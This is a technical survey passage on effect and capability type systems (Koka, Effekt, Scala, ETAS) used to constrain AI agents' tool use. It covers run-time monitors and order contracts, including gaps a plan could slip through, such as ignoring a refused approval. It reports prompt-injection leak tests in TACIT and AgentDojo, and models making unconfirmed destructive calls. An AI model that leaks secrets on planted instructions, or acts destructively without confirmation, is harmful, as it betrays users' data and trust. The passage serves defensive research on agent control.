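Tang and colleagues' modal effect types also take effects off the function arrow, but without capabilities. A function of type `a -> b` may use any effect that its surroundings allow. To allow more or fewer effects, the programmer puts a modality in front of the type, which changes the surroundings for everything inside that type.

An absolute modality, written in square brackets, replaces the surroundings:

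`read_file : [fs_read](string -> string)`

The function in the brackets can only read files, even in a plan that may also send mail. A plan can call it wherever `fs_read` is allowed. The empty brackets in the type of `for_each` mean that its own code needs no effects, so subeffecting lets a plan use it in any context, including one that allows mail. In that context, the callback's plain arrow allows mail too.

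A relative modality, written in angle brackets, adds to the surroundings. It is useful for handlers, such as the test handler that writes messages to a file:

`test_mail : [fs_write](<mail>(() -> a) -> a)`

Suppose that a plan may read and write files but not send mail. Inside `test_mail`, its callback may do all three, because the handler intercepts the mail. Koka would need a variable for the callback's other effects:

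`test_mail : (() -> <mail, fs_write | e> a) -> <fs_write | e> a`

With the absolute modality `[mail]` in place of `<mail>`, the handler could only test plans that do nothing except send mail.

The checker must ensure that a function whose type starts with square brackets uses only the effects listed in them. Suppose a tool receives a callback `f` with a plain arrow and tries to wrap it in a function of type `[fs_read](() -> a)`. The checker rejects the wrapper because the surroundings may allow `f` to send mail. It accepts the wrapper if `f` itself has type `[fs_read](() -> a)`. Similarly, a tool that expects a `<mail>` function accepts a `[mail]` function, but not the reverse, because the `<mail>` function may also use other effects from the surroundings.

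In the type of `fallback`, `[]((() -> a, () -> a) -> a)`, both callbacks may use any effect the surrounding context allows. The type again doesn't show which effects belong to which callback, unless the programmer marks one of the callbacks with an absolute modality. Tang and colleagues prove that their system can express, without effect variables, a row-based language in which each function can refer to only one effect variable. They expect this to cover most programs, though operations such as `fork` still need a variable.

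### Returning a callback

`probe` returns its first callback for later use, so its type must describe what the returned function can do. In `get_reader`, that function only reads a file, but Koka gave it a false `mail` label. The other systems compare as follows:

| System | Result type of `probe(f, g)` | What the function from `get_reader` may do according to its type |
|---|---|---|
| Frank | `{X}` | anything that the plan calling `get_reader` may do, including mail |
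| Effekt | `() => A at {f}` | read files |
| Scala | `() ->{f} A` | read files |
| Modal effect types | `() -> a` | anything that the plan calling `get_reader` may do, including mail |

Effekt and Scala avoid the false label by using the parameter's name, `f`, in the result type. At each call, the checker replaces `f` with the capabilities of the actual callback. These names serve the same purpose as effect variables, but the programmer needs them only when a function returns another function.

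In Effekt, the result must also be a box, which turns a second-class function into an ordinary value. *Effects, Capabilities, and Boxes* (Brachthäuser, Schuster and colleagues, 2022) introduced boxes. In a box's type, the part after `at` lists the capabilities that the boxed function may use, and a program can open the box only where those capabilities are available.

With modal effect types, the programmer can give the first callback the type `[fs_read](() -> a)`. The returned function then keeps its exact label, but `probe` no longer accepts other kinds of callbacks. A type that is both exact and general still needs an effect variable.

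Effekt is less precise in another case, where a function wraps a tool without calling it. `retrying` does this, so Koka gives `retrying` an empty row. Tang and Lindley (2025) point out in *Rows and Capabilities as Modal Effects* that Effekt's core language treats a function as calling every callback it receives. Effekt would therefore count `retrying(send_mail)` as using mail, although this call only builds a function.

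Scala's capture sets also stop a callback from keeping a file after `with_file` has closed it, without a separate effect variable for each file. The type might be

```
def with_file[T](path: String)(op: File^ => T): T
```

where the `^` marks the file as a capability. Suppose that `op` returns a function that reads the file. Fourment and Xu (2023), in *A Mechanized Theory of the Box Calculus*, explain how the checker rejects a similar program:

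1. The returned function has the file in its capture set, so `T` would have to mention the file.
2. The file exists only inside `with_file`, and the caller chooses `T` outside, where the file has no name.
3. The checker could replace the file with the universal capability, which covers all others. But Scala doesn't allow a type variable such as `T` to stand for a type with the universal capability, so it reports an error.

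The same method distinguishes a loop that calls its callback immediately from one that calls it later. Odersky and colleagues give the example of a lazy `map`, which calls its callback only when the program reads the next element. If the callback then throws an exception, the `try` block around the `map` may already have ended. The ordinary `for_each` returns a plain `List[B]`, while a lazy version would return `LazyList[B]^{f}`, which shows that the list still needs the capabilities of `f`.

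Modal effect types need a special rule for functions that leave a handler. Suppose that the plan inside `test_mail` returns a function that sends a message. If the surrounding plan calls it later, the test handler is no longer there to intercept the message. With the type above, the checker therefore accepts only results that don't depend on their surroundings, such as text or a function with an absolute modality. Another version accepts any result but keeps the modality on it:

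`test_mail : [fs_write](<mail>(() -> a) -> <mail> a)`

The returned function then has the type `<mail>(() -> ())`, so the type still shows that it may send mail.

### Storing callbacks

In Koka, putting `read_file` and `web_get` in one list gives both the row `<fs_read, net>`. Frank has the same limitation, because the functions stored in a data type share a hidden effect parameter. Lindley and colleagues use such a type to store a text parser's earlier states as functions, all with the same effects, so that the parser can go back when the user presses backspace. An earlier draft of their paper banned visible effect variables. They later allowed them, partly because a data type might need to store functions with different effects, but they hadn't yet found a convincing use for them.

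In Effekt, a program must box functions before storing them. A pair of boxes can list different capabilities for each:

`Tuple2[String => String at {files}, String => String at {web}]`

Scala writes the capture sets inside the type of the pair:

`Pair[String ->{files} String, String ->{web} String]`

The pair has an empty capture set, although it contains two functions that hold capabilities. The checker counts `files` only when the program takes out the first function, and `web` only when it takes out the second. This is called capture tunnelling. Fourment and Xu explain that without it, a program that took out one function would also appear to use the other's capabilities. Scala does this with boxes like Effekt's, which programmers don't have to write. *Formalizing Box Inference for Capture Calculus* (2023) describes how the compiler can insert them.

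Boxes also have a drawback. According to *What's in the Box* (2025), they prevent the type system from tracking the effects of a data structure's elements through the structure's name. A post on Scala's user forum, *Suspicious reach capability error*, gives an example of a function that takes the first function out of a list and runs it. Scala 3.8 rejected this code and suggested adding a variable for the capabilities of the list's elements, so the programmer had to write something very much like an effect variable.

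With modal effect types, a pair of tools can have one modality for both or a separate one for each:

```
[fs_read, net](string -> string, string -> string)
([fs_read](string -> string), [net](string -> string))
```

The second type records which tool does what. Relative modalities can also appear inside a pair, for example to store two callbacks that need different handlers. Frank can't do this, because it allows the equivalent mark only on a function's parameters.

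### Translating rows and capabilities into one system

Tang and Lindley compare the two approaches by translating both into an extended version of modal effect types. They use the core languages of Koka and Effekt. Leaving out some details, the translations are:

| Original type | Translation |
|---|---|
| Koka function, `a -> e b` | `[e](a -> b)` |
| Effekt function with a callback `f` of type `() => A` and result `B` | `forall x. <x>([x](() -> A) -> B)` |
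| Effekt box, `() => A at {mailer}` | `[mailer](() -> A)` |

A Koka function becomes a function with an absolute modality, which means it carries its effects with it and a plan can call it only where all of them are allowed. An Effekt function gets a relative modality, so it can also use whatever is in scope around it. Once the program boxes an Effekt function, its modality becomes absolute and the same restriction applies as for a Koka function.

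The variable `x` in the second row stands for the effects of the callback. Effekt's types therefore contain effect polymorphism, but each callback gets its own variable, which the programmer doesn't have to write. Effekt handles `probe` better than Koka does because the two callbacks of `probe` get separate variables, and the translation of Effekt uses sets of effects, which can contain both.

Tang and Lindley prove that both translations preserve types and that the translated programs behave like the originals. The translations mostly just add modalities and leave a program's structure unchanged. They run in one direction only, so they can't turn Koka programs into Effekt programs. Tang and Lindley leave the reverse translations, and a translation of Scala's capture checking, to future work.

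Tang and Lindley also translated an early version of Effekt without boxes. Its second-class functions became ordinary functions, with nothing added. They conclude that a language can have types as short as Effekt's and still let programs return functions.

### Adding effects to existing libraries

The strongest practical argument for capabilities and modal effect types is that they require fewer changes to existing code. A library written without effects in mind might declare `for_each` with the type `(list<a>, a -> b) -> list<b>`. In Koka, a function with this type would accept only pure callbacks. To allow effectful ones, someone would have to add an effect variable to the type of every function that takes a callback, even in libraries that have no effects themselves. Tang and colleagues consider this a mild burden for new code but a serious problem for a language such as OCaml, which has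 millions of lines of existing code.

Odersky and colleagues also blame this burden for the slow spread of effect systems. The burden is worse in object-oriented languages, where almost every method acts as a higher-order function because the objects it receives have methods of their own. With capture checking, the existing type of `for_each` accepts callbacks with effects. Fourment and Xu likewise argue that existing Scala code wouldn't need a complete rewrite.

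Functions that return callbacks or lazy lists still need capture sets, and generic code that runs functions from a list may need a variable. Capture checking also depends on features that many languages lack. Tang and colleagues mention parameters that the compiler fills in automatically and types that can refer to program variables. According to the official Scala documentation, programmers still have to turn on capture checking with an experimental import.

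Rows tell a reader more when a tool's type is read on its own. The row `<fs_write, mail>` on the arrow of `archive` lists everything `archive` may do, wherever a plan calls it. In Scala, Odersky and colleagues count the capabilities a method uses as part of its object. If `archive` were a method of an object that holds `files` and `mailer`, the method's type alone wouldn't show either one. The parameter type `A => B` likewise sets no limit on a callback, so a tool that should reject callbacks that send mail needs a more specific type.

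Koka's inference also reduces the burden of writing new programs, and modal effect types don't yet offer as much inference. Tang and colleagues' prototype adds and removes modalities automatically, but it relies on type annotations and requires explicit types whenever a program uses a generic function such as `for_each`. *Bidirectional Typing with Freezing, Skeletons, and Ghosts* (2026) describes a newer prototype that can also infer when a type variable should stand for a type with a modality.

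## Order and handled requests, which a row does not record

Even a precise row leaves out the order of a plan's actions and how often they happen. These three plans use the same two tools:

```
fun ask_first(path, text)
  if ask_person("Save this file?") then
    write_file(path, text)

fun ask_later(path, text)
  write_file(path, text)
  ask_person("Was that all right?")

fun save_ten(paths, text)
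  if ask_person("Save this file?") then
    for_each(paths, fn(path) write_file(path, text))
```

`ask_first` asks before it writes. `ask_later` writes first, so the person's answer comes too late to prevent the write. Given a list of ten paths, `save_ten` asks about one file and then writes all ten. All three have the row `<approve, fs_write>`, and both labels are accurate for each.

The checker loses the order and number of actions when it takes the union of two steps' effects. The order is lost because ε₁ ∪ ε₂ equals ε₂ ∪ ε₁, and the number is lost because ε ∪ ε equals ε. Koka allows repeated labels in a row, but they show how many handlers a plan needs, not how many actions it performs.

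A row also omits requests that a handler intercepts. Suppose that `dry_run` intercepts every call to `write_file`, does nothing and lets the plan continue. Then `dry_run(fn() ask_later(path, text))` has the row `<approve>`. This is correct, because no file changes. But people usually do a dry run to find out what a plan would do for real, and a plan that only asks for approval would have the same row.

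### Two descriptions of every function

Most effect systems track only the set of things that may happen, according to *Effect Systems as Abstract Interpretations* (2026). Researchers began to add order fairly early, at first to track the messages that programs send in Concurrent ML, a language for programs with several processes. A row needs only union, but these systems need two operators, one to combine alternative branches and one to combine consecutive steps.

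ETAS, the agent language that Tan and colleagues published in July 2026 and revised in November, has both a row and an ordered description. A function type in ETAS looks like this:

`a -> b ! ε ▷ A`

The row ε contains the escaping effects, which the function leaves for its caller to handle or permit. The summary A describes which actions the function may request and in what order. A request is a plan's attempt to perform an action. If the action happens, ETAS calls this a commit. A handler can intercept a request before the commit, and the runtime, which executes the program, can deny it.

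A summary has three operators. `A ; B` means A and then B, `A ⊔ B` means one of the two, and `A*` means A any number of times, including none. `1` stands for no requests. The rules for combining rows and summaries are, in simplified form:

| Code | Row | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| one step, then another | ε₁ ∪ ε₂ | A₁ ; A₂ |
| a test with two branches | ε₀ ∪ ε₁ ∪ ε₂ | A₀ ; (A₁ ⊔ A₂) |
| code inside a handler for the labels *H* | (ε₁ \ *H*) ∪ ε₂ | A₁, with each handled request marked as handled and followed by the handler's own requests |

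The row column is the same as in Park's system. It includes ε₂, the effects of the handler's own code, because operations in that code "escape the handler", as Plotkin and Pretnar put it in *Handling Algebraic Effects* (2013).

The summary column differs in that nothing ever removes a request. With `g` for a request to `ask_person` and `w` for a request to `write_file`, the plans now look different:

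| Plan | Row | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| `ask_first` | `{approve, fs_write}` | `g ; (w ⊔ 1)` |
| `ask_later` | `{approve, fs_write}` | `w ; g` |
| `save_ten` | `{approve, fs_write}` | `g ; (w* ⊔ 1)` |
| `ask_later` inside `dry_run` | `{approve}` | `w`, handled, then `g` |

ETAS handlers are more limited than those of Koka or Eff. A handler can resume the plan at most once for each request, so it can't send an invitation twice by running the rest of the plan again. It also can't give a plan permissions that the plan doesn't already have.

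### From a summary to a finite-state check

Programmers restrict the order of requests with a contract, which ETAS calls a trace spec. In Tan and colleagues' `ApprovedApply` example, an agent must ask for approval before it applies a change. `ask_first` has the same structure, and its summary covers two sequences of requests: `g` alone if the person says no, and `g` followed by `w` if the person says yes.

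The contract consists of three rules. The plan may ask for approval, it may write, and a request for approval must come before any write. ETAS forbids every action that a contract doesn't mention. The sequences that satisfy these rules are

`1 ⊔ g ; (g ⊔ w)*`

So the plan either does nothing, or it asks first and then asks and writes as often as it likes.

The compiler turns the contract into a machine with a finite number of states:

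| Current state | After `g` | After `w` |
|---|---|---|
| not asked | asked | violation |
| asked | asked | asked |
| violation | violation | violation |

It then follows the summary through the machine, tracking every state the plan could be in. `ask_first` starts in "not asked", and `g` moves it to "asked". If the person says yes, `w` leaves it in "asked"; otherwise nothing further happens. Both branches end in "asked", so no run of `ask_first` can violate the contract.

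The check can also end in two other ways. Here is a plan that asks for approval only if its caller wants it to:

```
fun maybe_ask(path, text, careful)
  if careful then ask_person("Save this file?")
  write_file(path, text)
```

| Plan | Possible states after the last write | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| `ask_first` | asked | proved |
| `ask_later` | violation | rejected |
| `maybe_ask` | asked, violation | left to a run-time monitor |

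The compiler rejects a plan if an action leads to a violation from every state the plan could be in. If the action leads to a violation from only some of those states, the compiler accepts the plan and adds a monitor, which runs the same machine alongside the plan. `maybe_ask` then works normally if `careful` is true; otherwise, the monitor blocks the write and the plan gets an error, which it can handle like any other.

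Some contracts need a monitor because they depend on values that are unknown before the run. In one of Tan and colleagues' examples, an agent drafts a report, saves it and mails it. The compiler can prove that approval comes before the mail, but it can't determine which file path the agent will use or whether the approval will still be recent.

A plan may also get a monitor that never has to intervene. Suppose that `maybe_ask` tested `careful` a second time and wrote the file only if it was true. Every write would then follow an approval, but the summary would be `(g ⊔ 1) ; (w ⊔ 1)`, which includes a write on its own, because the rules treat the two tests as independent. Like a false label, this sequence describes something that cannot happen. It does less harm than a false label that the user forbids, because the plan can still run.

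At run time, each request goes through these steps:

1. The monitor checks whether the contract allows the request. If not, the runtime denies it.
2. If a handler for the action surrounds the call, the runtime records the request as handled and runs the handler's code.
3. Otherwise, the runtime checks that the row for the current function covers the action and that the contract allows the commit. Only then does it call the tool.

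The contract comes before the handler, so a dry run of `ask_later` fails as a real run would, even though the dry run would not have changed any files. This makes dry runs a better test of whether a plan follows the rules.

### What an order contract still allows

`save_ten` passes the check too. After the first approval, the state stays "asked" however many files it writes. A machine with the same number of states could return to "not asked" after every write, so that each file needs a new approval. But ETAS contracts can only allow an action, forbid it, or require one action before another, and combine such rules with "and" and "or", so they can't make an approval expire after one write.

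The contract also does not depend on the person's answer. If a plan calls `ask_person`, disregards the result and writes the file anyway, its summary is `g ; w`, which the compiler proves to be safe. The events record that `ask_person` was called, but not whether the person agreed.

One of the longer examples from Tan and colleagues has the same gap. An agent has up to six rounds to repair a bug, and its contract allows it to merge a change into the main version of the software only after a test run and a request for review. A failed test run satisfies the test requirement, and so does a test run from the first round when the agent merges a different change in the sixth. The program avoids both problems only because its code checks that the latest tests passed before it merges, so a reviewer has to read that check as well as the contract.

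### Loops, recursion and model choices

ETAS translates loops into recursive functions, and a summary describes repetition with a star, which doesn't record the number of rounds. The summary of a loop that runs six times also allows six thousand, so ETAS enforces limits on attempts separately, while the program runs. The calculus doesn't cover those limits.

Recursion can also blur the order. The following plan asks about every change in a list and then writes the ones that the person approved:

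```
fun apply_all(changes)
  match changes
    Nil -> ()
    Cons(change, rest) ->
      val ok = ask_person(change.question)
      apply_all(rest)
      if ok then write_file(change.path, change.text)
```

With three changes, a run makes three requests for approval and then at most three writes. No summary built from these operators can express, for lists of any length, that writes never outnumber approvals. The simplest sound summary is `(g ⊔ w)*`, which allows requests and writes in any order. Because it includes sequences that start with a write, a compiler using it would have to leave the contract to a monitor, even though `apply_all` always asks first.

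Agents that let a model choose the tools have the same problem. If the model can call `ask_person` and `write_file` at any time, any sound summary must include the possibility of a write without an approval. The compiler can then prove very little about order, so the monitor has to do most of the checking. Proofs about order succeed mainly where the program's own code fixes the sequence of calls.

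A contract can at least narrow the model's choice of tools. Tan and colleagues describe a research agent with four tools, for searching the web, searching for papers, reading a code repository and querying a database. A flow that calls this agent has a contract that allows only paper search, so the compiler removes the other three tools for that call. This gets rid of idle labels without the need to write a second agent.

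### Rows without variables

ETAS gives up the effect polymorphism that `for_each` has in Koka. Tan and colleagues use row variables as placeholders during inference, but a finished row in the core calculus is a set of operations from a fixed list. Only types can be generic. A type variable can stand for a whole function type, including its row and summary, so a function that only returns or stores its callback can accept any callback. A function that calls its callback needs the callback to have a definite row and summary.

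For a reusable `for_each`, this brings back the choice between accepting few callbacks and giving every call too many labels. The summary makes the choice harder, because it fixes the order as well. Suppose that `for_each` should accept callbacks that ask and write in any order. The callback's summary must then be `(g ⊔ w)*`, and every call to `for_each` gets that summary too. Here is what happens to a plan that runs `ask_first` on each file in a folder:

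| How the plan loops | Summary | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| a built-in loop | `(g ; (w ⊔ 1))*` | proved |
| `for_each` with a fixed callback type | `(g ⊔ w)*` | left to a run-time monitor |

Both versions perform the same actions. In the built-in loop, the plan's state is "not asked" before the first round and "asked" after it, and no write can happen in between without an approval. The fixed type of `for_each` discards that information. An ETAS programmer who wants proofs about order would do better to write loops out or to keep several versions of each higher-order tool.

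The general effect system in Gordon's *Polymorphic Iterable Sequential Effect Systems* (2018) records the order of effects and still has effect variables. It works with any collection of effects that has an operator for branches and one for sequence and obeys certain laws. For most such collections, Gordon also derives an operator for repetition. This operator is as precise as possible wherever it exists, and it agrees with the ones that earlier researchers designed by hand. *A Generic Approach to Flow-Sensitive Polymorphic Effects* (2017), which introduced this approach, calls effect polymorphism "essential for any real use".

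With variables `s` and `t` for the summaries of the callbacks, the office agent's higher-order tools could have these summaries:

| Tool | Summary of a call |
|---|---|
| `for_each(items, f)` | `s*` |
| `retry(f)` | `s ; s*` |
| `fallback(f, g)` | `s ; (t ⊔ 1)` |

If the callback of `for_each` is `ask_first`, then `s` is `g ; (w ⊔ 1)`, and the call gets the same summary as the built-in loop. The summary of `fallback` also records that the second callback never runs before the first, which no row can express.

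### What the theorems assume

Tan and colleagues prove that a well-typed program never gets stuck. They also prove that the program's row covers every action it commits, except those that a remaining run-time check covers, and that its summary covers every sequence of events it can produce. Therefore, no run violates its contract. They also prove that handlers never erase a request from the record. They did the proofs on paper and leave a machine-checked version to future work.

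Like other effect systems, ETAS relies on correct descriptions of its tools and handlers. The theorems also assume that every action passes through the runtime, and that before each action the runtime performs every check on it that the compiler left undone.

One of the agent failures that Tan and colleagues cite as motivation is a reviewing agent that saved an image during a read-only task. A row without a label for writing would have prevented this, assuming the agent could write only through the runtime.

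Another failure occurred in cybersecurity tests of the model Claude. According to its developer, Anthropic, the testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found four such incidents, all in tests from the same outside partner. Everyone believed a handler was intercepting Claude's actions, but no handler existed. ETAS records whether a handler intercepted a request or the runtime committed it, so someone could have found the mistake in its log. But if somebody had described a real network tool to the compiler as a simulated one, the compiler would have wrongly treated it as simulated.

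### Tests of ETAS

Tan and colleagues tested ETAS on ten scenarios with controllers for coding agents (the programs that direct an agent's steps) and on six compiler fixtures (small test programs with a known correct result). Four of the fixtures were mutations, programs that had been deliberately altered. The tests checked whether functions stay within their declared effects, whether operations happen in the required order, and whether handled requests remain visible. ETAS gave the expected result every time.

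These tests show that the implementation follows the rules on simple cases, and the mutations show that it doesn't just accept everything. There are too few tests to estimate how often it goes wrong. Even if the 16 cases were a random sample of agent programs, 16 correct results would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 17%, at the 95% confidence level. Tan and colleagues also chose the cases to exercise particular features, so the results don't show how many ordinary plans the compiler could prove safe and how many would need a monitor.

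Other measurements concern speed and cost. If two steps don't depend on each other and the contract allows either order, the compiler can run them at the same time. Lucassen and Gifford wanted effects for a similar purpose in the 1980s. The compiler can also move a repeated search out of a loop if the result stays the same. Optimizations for agents cut execution time by 23.2%. In 12 workflows, optimizations aimed at the text sent to the model cut that text by 67.8%, counting only runs in which both the original and optimized versions got the right answer.

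## Experiments with agents and typed tools

Three projects from 2026 provide evidence on how often plans written by a language model pass such a check and what the check then prevents, which the tests by Tan and colleagues don't show. The TACIT experiments, which use a system for agents that write Scala code, are about leaks of confidential data. The EffectWorld experiments, set in a simulated office and shop, are about conduct, such as deleting something without asking. A checker built on λ_A, a small formal language for describing agents, looks for errors in configuration files. None of these projects measured how many labels in an inferred row are false or idle.

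### A wrapper that accepts only pure callbacks

TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types) comes from EPFL, a university in Lausanne. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) presented it in the conference paper *Securing Agents With Tracked Capabilities*. An online version is titled *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*.

In TACIT, an agent sends Scala snippets to an MCP server instead of calling tools one at a time. The server compiles the snippets with capture checking turned on and runs only those that compile. Snippets can reach files, the network and other programs only through TACIT's library, whose functions require capabilities.

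TACIT's main protection against leaks is a restriction on callbacks. Suppose that the office agent's model runs on another company's computers, so that everything the model reads leaves the office. The user can mark certain folders as classified. A file in such a folder doesn't reach the snippet as a plain `String` but inside a wrapper, `Classified[String]`:

```
trait Classified[+T]:
  def map[B](op: T -> B): Classified[B]
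```

`map` runs a callback on the hidden text. In Scala, the arrow `->` means that the callback may not hold any capabilities. In Koka's notation, the type would be

`map : (classified<a>, a -> <> b) -> <> classified<b>`

`for_each` accepts callbacks with any effects, `quietly` accepts any callback that doesn't send mail, and `map` accepts only callbacks with no effects. Nobody has to update `map` when the agent gets a new tool such as `post_chat`, as long as the tool requires a capability.

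Here are two uses of `map`:

```
val contract = readClassified("secrets/contract.txt")
val out = access("summary.txt")

contract.map(text => text.length)
contract.map(text => out.write(text))
```

The compiler accepts the call that measures the text's length. It rejects the call that writes the text to an ordinary file:

1. The callback uses the file `out`, so its type is `String ->{out} Unit`.
2. `map` requires a callback with an empty capture set.
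3. The set `{out}` doesn't fit into the empty set, so the snippet doesn't compile and no part of it runs.

A pure callback can return the secret text, but `map` wraps the result again. If the agent prints the wrapped result, the model receives only `Classified(****)`, while the user sees the text through a separate channel. The callback also can't request new access to files or the network, because the functions that grant it themselves require a capability.

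Koka's empty row rules out exceptions, but TACIT allows them because errors such as division by zero can happen almost anywhere. An error message might contain the secret, so TACIT catches exceptions at run time and turns them into ordinary values, which can stay inside the wrapper.

To summarize a contract, the agent needs a language model that is allowed to read it. TACIT provides a function, `chat`, that sends classified text to a separate, trusted model and returns the answer in a wrapper. The type of `chat` includes no capability, so the checker treats the call as pure. This is safe only if the trusted model doesn't keep the text or use it in later answers. The type system can't check that condition, just as it can't check the effect labels of tools.

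The checks also depend on agents having no way around the type system. TACIT therefore forbids features such as unchecked type casts, which could stop the compiler from tracking a capability. According to lampepfl's *TACIT*, the project's code repository, TACIT at first enforced these bans by searching snippets for forbidden patterns, because Scala's own safe mode was still under development. Such a search finds only listed patterns. The repository also advises users to turn off the agent's built-in file, shell and web tools, because these bypass TACIT.

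### Tests for leaks

TACIT's developers gave agents a sample software project with a secret folder that contained access keys, a database and confidential documents. They ran 131 trials for each model and mode. In 120, the user asked for something legitimate, but a file contained planted instructions to reveal secrets. These trials combined 12 tasks with 10 attacks. In the other 11, the user's own request was malicious, and six included a false justification.

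The modes differed in whether the secrets were in wrappers (classified) or in plain text (unclassified). The table shows the share of trials in which no secret appeared in the agent's output:

| Model | Trials | Classified | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | planted instructions (120) | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | malicious requests (11) | 100% | 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | all (131) | 100% | 98.5% |
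| MiniMax M2.5 | planted instructions (120) | 100% | 97.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | malicious requests (11) | 100% | 27.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | all (131) | 100% | 91.6% |

Without wrappers, Claude leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax in 11. Eight of MiniMax's leaks followed malicious requests, so the wrapper helped most when the model's training failed to make it refuse.

On their own, 131 trials with no leaks are compatible with a leak rate of up to about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. The typing rule is a stronger reason for confidence because it applies to every callback, whatever led the model to write it. The core of capture checking has machine-checked proofs, but not yet all of safe mode does. The wrapper protects only files marked as classified.

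The agents could still do useful work with wrappers. Claude completed 99.2% of the 120 legitimate tasks with them and 83.3% without them, while MiniMax completed 90.0% and 88.3%. The developers suspect that Claude's lower score without wrappers is partly an artifact of the setup, because Claude often exceeded the time or turn limit and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an attack.

TACIT was also tested on AgentDojo, an existing benchmark with planted instructions in banking, office, chat and travel tasks. In 1,926 trials with two other models, one attack succeeded. AgentDojo counted it as a success because the agent quoted a public review that mentioned the attacker's hotel, although the agent booked the correct hotel.

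The developers compared these results with published ones for CaMeL, a system that tracks where confidential data goes while a program runs. One attack succeeded against CaMeL as well. The two systems' task scores sometimes differed widely, although the developers call them comparable. With the model o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 52.9% of the office tasks and CaMeL 81.4%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed 64.3% of the travel tasks and CaMeL 1.4%.

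CaMeL doesn't let agents define their own functions. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* explains that lifting this ban while still checking programs in advance would require a precise analysis of where functions go, which can take exponential time. Capture checking avoids this analysis because each function's type lists its capabilities. Lucassen put effects into procedure types for much the same reason.

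TACIT's developers list several things that it doesn't protect against:

- **Wrong answers.** A snippet can pass every check and still summarize the contract incorrectly.
- **Timing.** A pure callback may take longer for some texts than for others, so its running time can reveal a little about the text.
- **External commands.** Once a snippet starts another program, the type system no longer applies, and the only remaining limit is the list of permitted commands.

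For external commands, they recommend adding a sandbox, which restricts a program from the outside. A sandbox alone wouldn't prevent the leaks in these tests, because the agent is allowed both to read the secret file and to send text to its model, and the leak comes from combining the two.

### Whether models can write the code

To find out whether typed Scala makes agents less capable, TACIT's developers used two standard benchmarks. τ²-bench simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, and SWE-bench Lite consists of 300 real software problems. The same models worked on the tasks with ordinary tool calls and with Scala snippets:

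| Tasks | Model | Tool calls | Scala | Snippets that needed a retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% | 1.58% |
| Airline | MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% | 1.43% |
| Airline | DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% | 7.93% |
| Shop | gpt-oss-120b | 53.3% | 57.0% | 0.32% |
| Shop | MiniMax M2.5 | 75.1% | 77.5% | 0.33% |
| Shop | DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.6% | 75.5% | 1.57% |
| Software problems | MiniMax M2.5 | 43.3% | 41.7% | not reported |

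Scala scored slightly higher on all the customer service tasks and slightly lower on the software problems, by five tasks out of 300. When a snippet failed to compile, the agent read the error message and usually fixed the code in one or two attempts.

The customer service scores say less about effects than about typed code in general. The airline's cancellation tool, for example, has this signature:

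`def cancelReservation(reservationId: String): Reservation`

None of the airline and shop tools, including this tool, takes a capability as a parameter. The software problems and the leak tests are better evidence that models can work with capabilities, because the snippets in those tests needed capabilities for files and commands.

Many of the compilation errors had nothing to do with effects, such as forgetting that a value might be missing or writing a dollar sign incorrectly. Others were like the one in this function, shown here in shortened form:

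```
def describeFile(entry: FileEntry): Unit =
  println(entry.name)
```

The model declared `entry` with the pure type `FileEntry`, but files from the library hold a capability, so the parameter needs the type `FileEntry^`. The function is harmless and only its annotation is wrong. Koka would have inferred the type, but such annotations may be less of a burden for a model that can correct them from an error message than they are for people.

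Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, a follow-up from the same university, put the model call inside a Scala program:

`val day: String = agent("Find a free day for the meeting")`

When the program reaches this line, the model writes code for the task. The compiler checks that the code produces a `String` and uses only names available at that point. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult research questions, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the model's code, with an average of 0.7 retries per question. The agent answered 27.1% of the questions correctly. On τ²-bench, LACUNA solved 76.0% of 392 tasks, about as many as an ordinary agent.

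LACUNA rejects faulty code before any of it runs. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, the model's code subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns text where the program expects a number. The compiler rejects the code, so the balance is still 100 when the model tries again. A run-time monitor like the one in ETAS might stop a plan only after its earlier steps had changed something.

Capture checking is optional in LACUNA. When it is on, the model's code can use only the capabilities available at the line that calls `agent`. That code may itself call `agent`, and the nested call can use everything the outer one could, plus any variables the outer code has added. Permissions therefore don't shrink automatically when agents are nested.

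### Teaching models about effects

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, tried to change the models themselves. Their EffectWorld has an office with 18 tools and an online shop with 17. Every tool has one of four effects, each with its own rule:

| Effect | Meaning | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| pure | only computes | find the date of next Friday | don't call it if you already know the answer |
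| read | looks at data without changing it | list emails | don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| write | makes a change that the agent can correct later | move a meeting | read the current data first |
| destructive | makes a change that nobody can take back | send an email, pay for an order | propose it and wait for confirmation |

Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipient may already have read it. Each tool also has a list of the data it reads and writes, and a flag for whether repeating a call makes a difference. A Koka row has no place for this flag, although it matters for tools such as `retry`. Kovalenko and Redchych cite an experiment by Jiapeng Li in which leading models repeated a write in 56–74% of the cases where the first attempt was still under way or the request had arrived twice.

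After each run, a program called a verifier replays the recorded calls from the same starting data. It counts three kinds of violation:

- a destructive call without an earlier confirmation
- a repeated write that has a further effect, such as creating the same meeting twice
- a write to data that the agent hadn't read first

This method needs no human or model as a judge, but it covers only the recorded runs.

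Kovalenko and Redchych trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on correct examples from the office. The original model solved 53% of familiar kinds of office tasks and made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls in 498 such tasks. After training, it solved 99%, and the first trained version committed no violations. On a harder set of office tasks, which included unfamiliar kinds, the success rate rose from 52% to about 81% and violations fell from 0.15 per task to less than 0.01.

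In the shop, whose tools didn't appear in the EffectWorld training examples, the trained model solved more tasks but asked for confirmation less reliably. These are the results for 547 shop tasks:

| Version of the model | Tasks solved | Unconfirmed destructive calls |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.4% | 7 |
| Trained on correct examples | 82.6% | 24 |
| Same, with effects in the tool descriptions and some tools renamed | 83.9% | 19 |
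| Same as the second row, with added examples of declining unsuitable tools | 73.9% | 64 |
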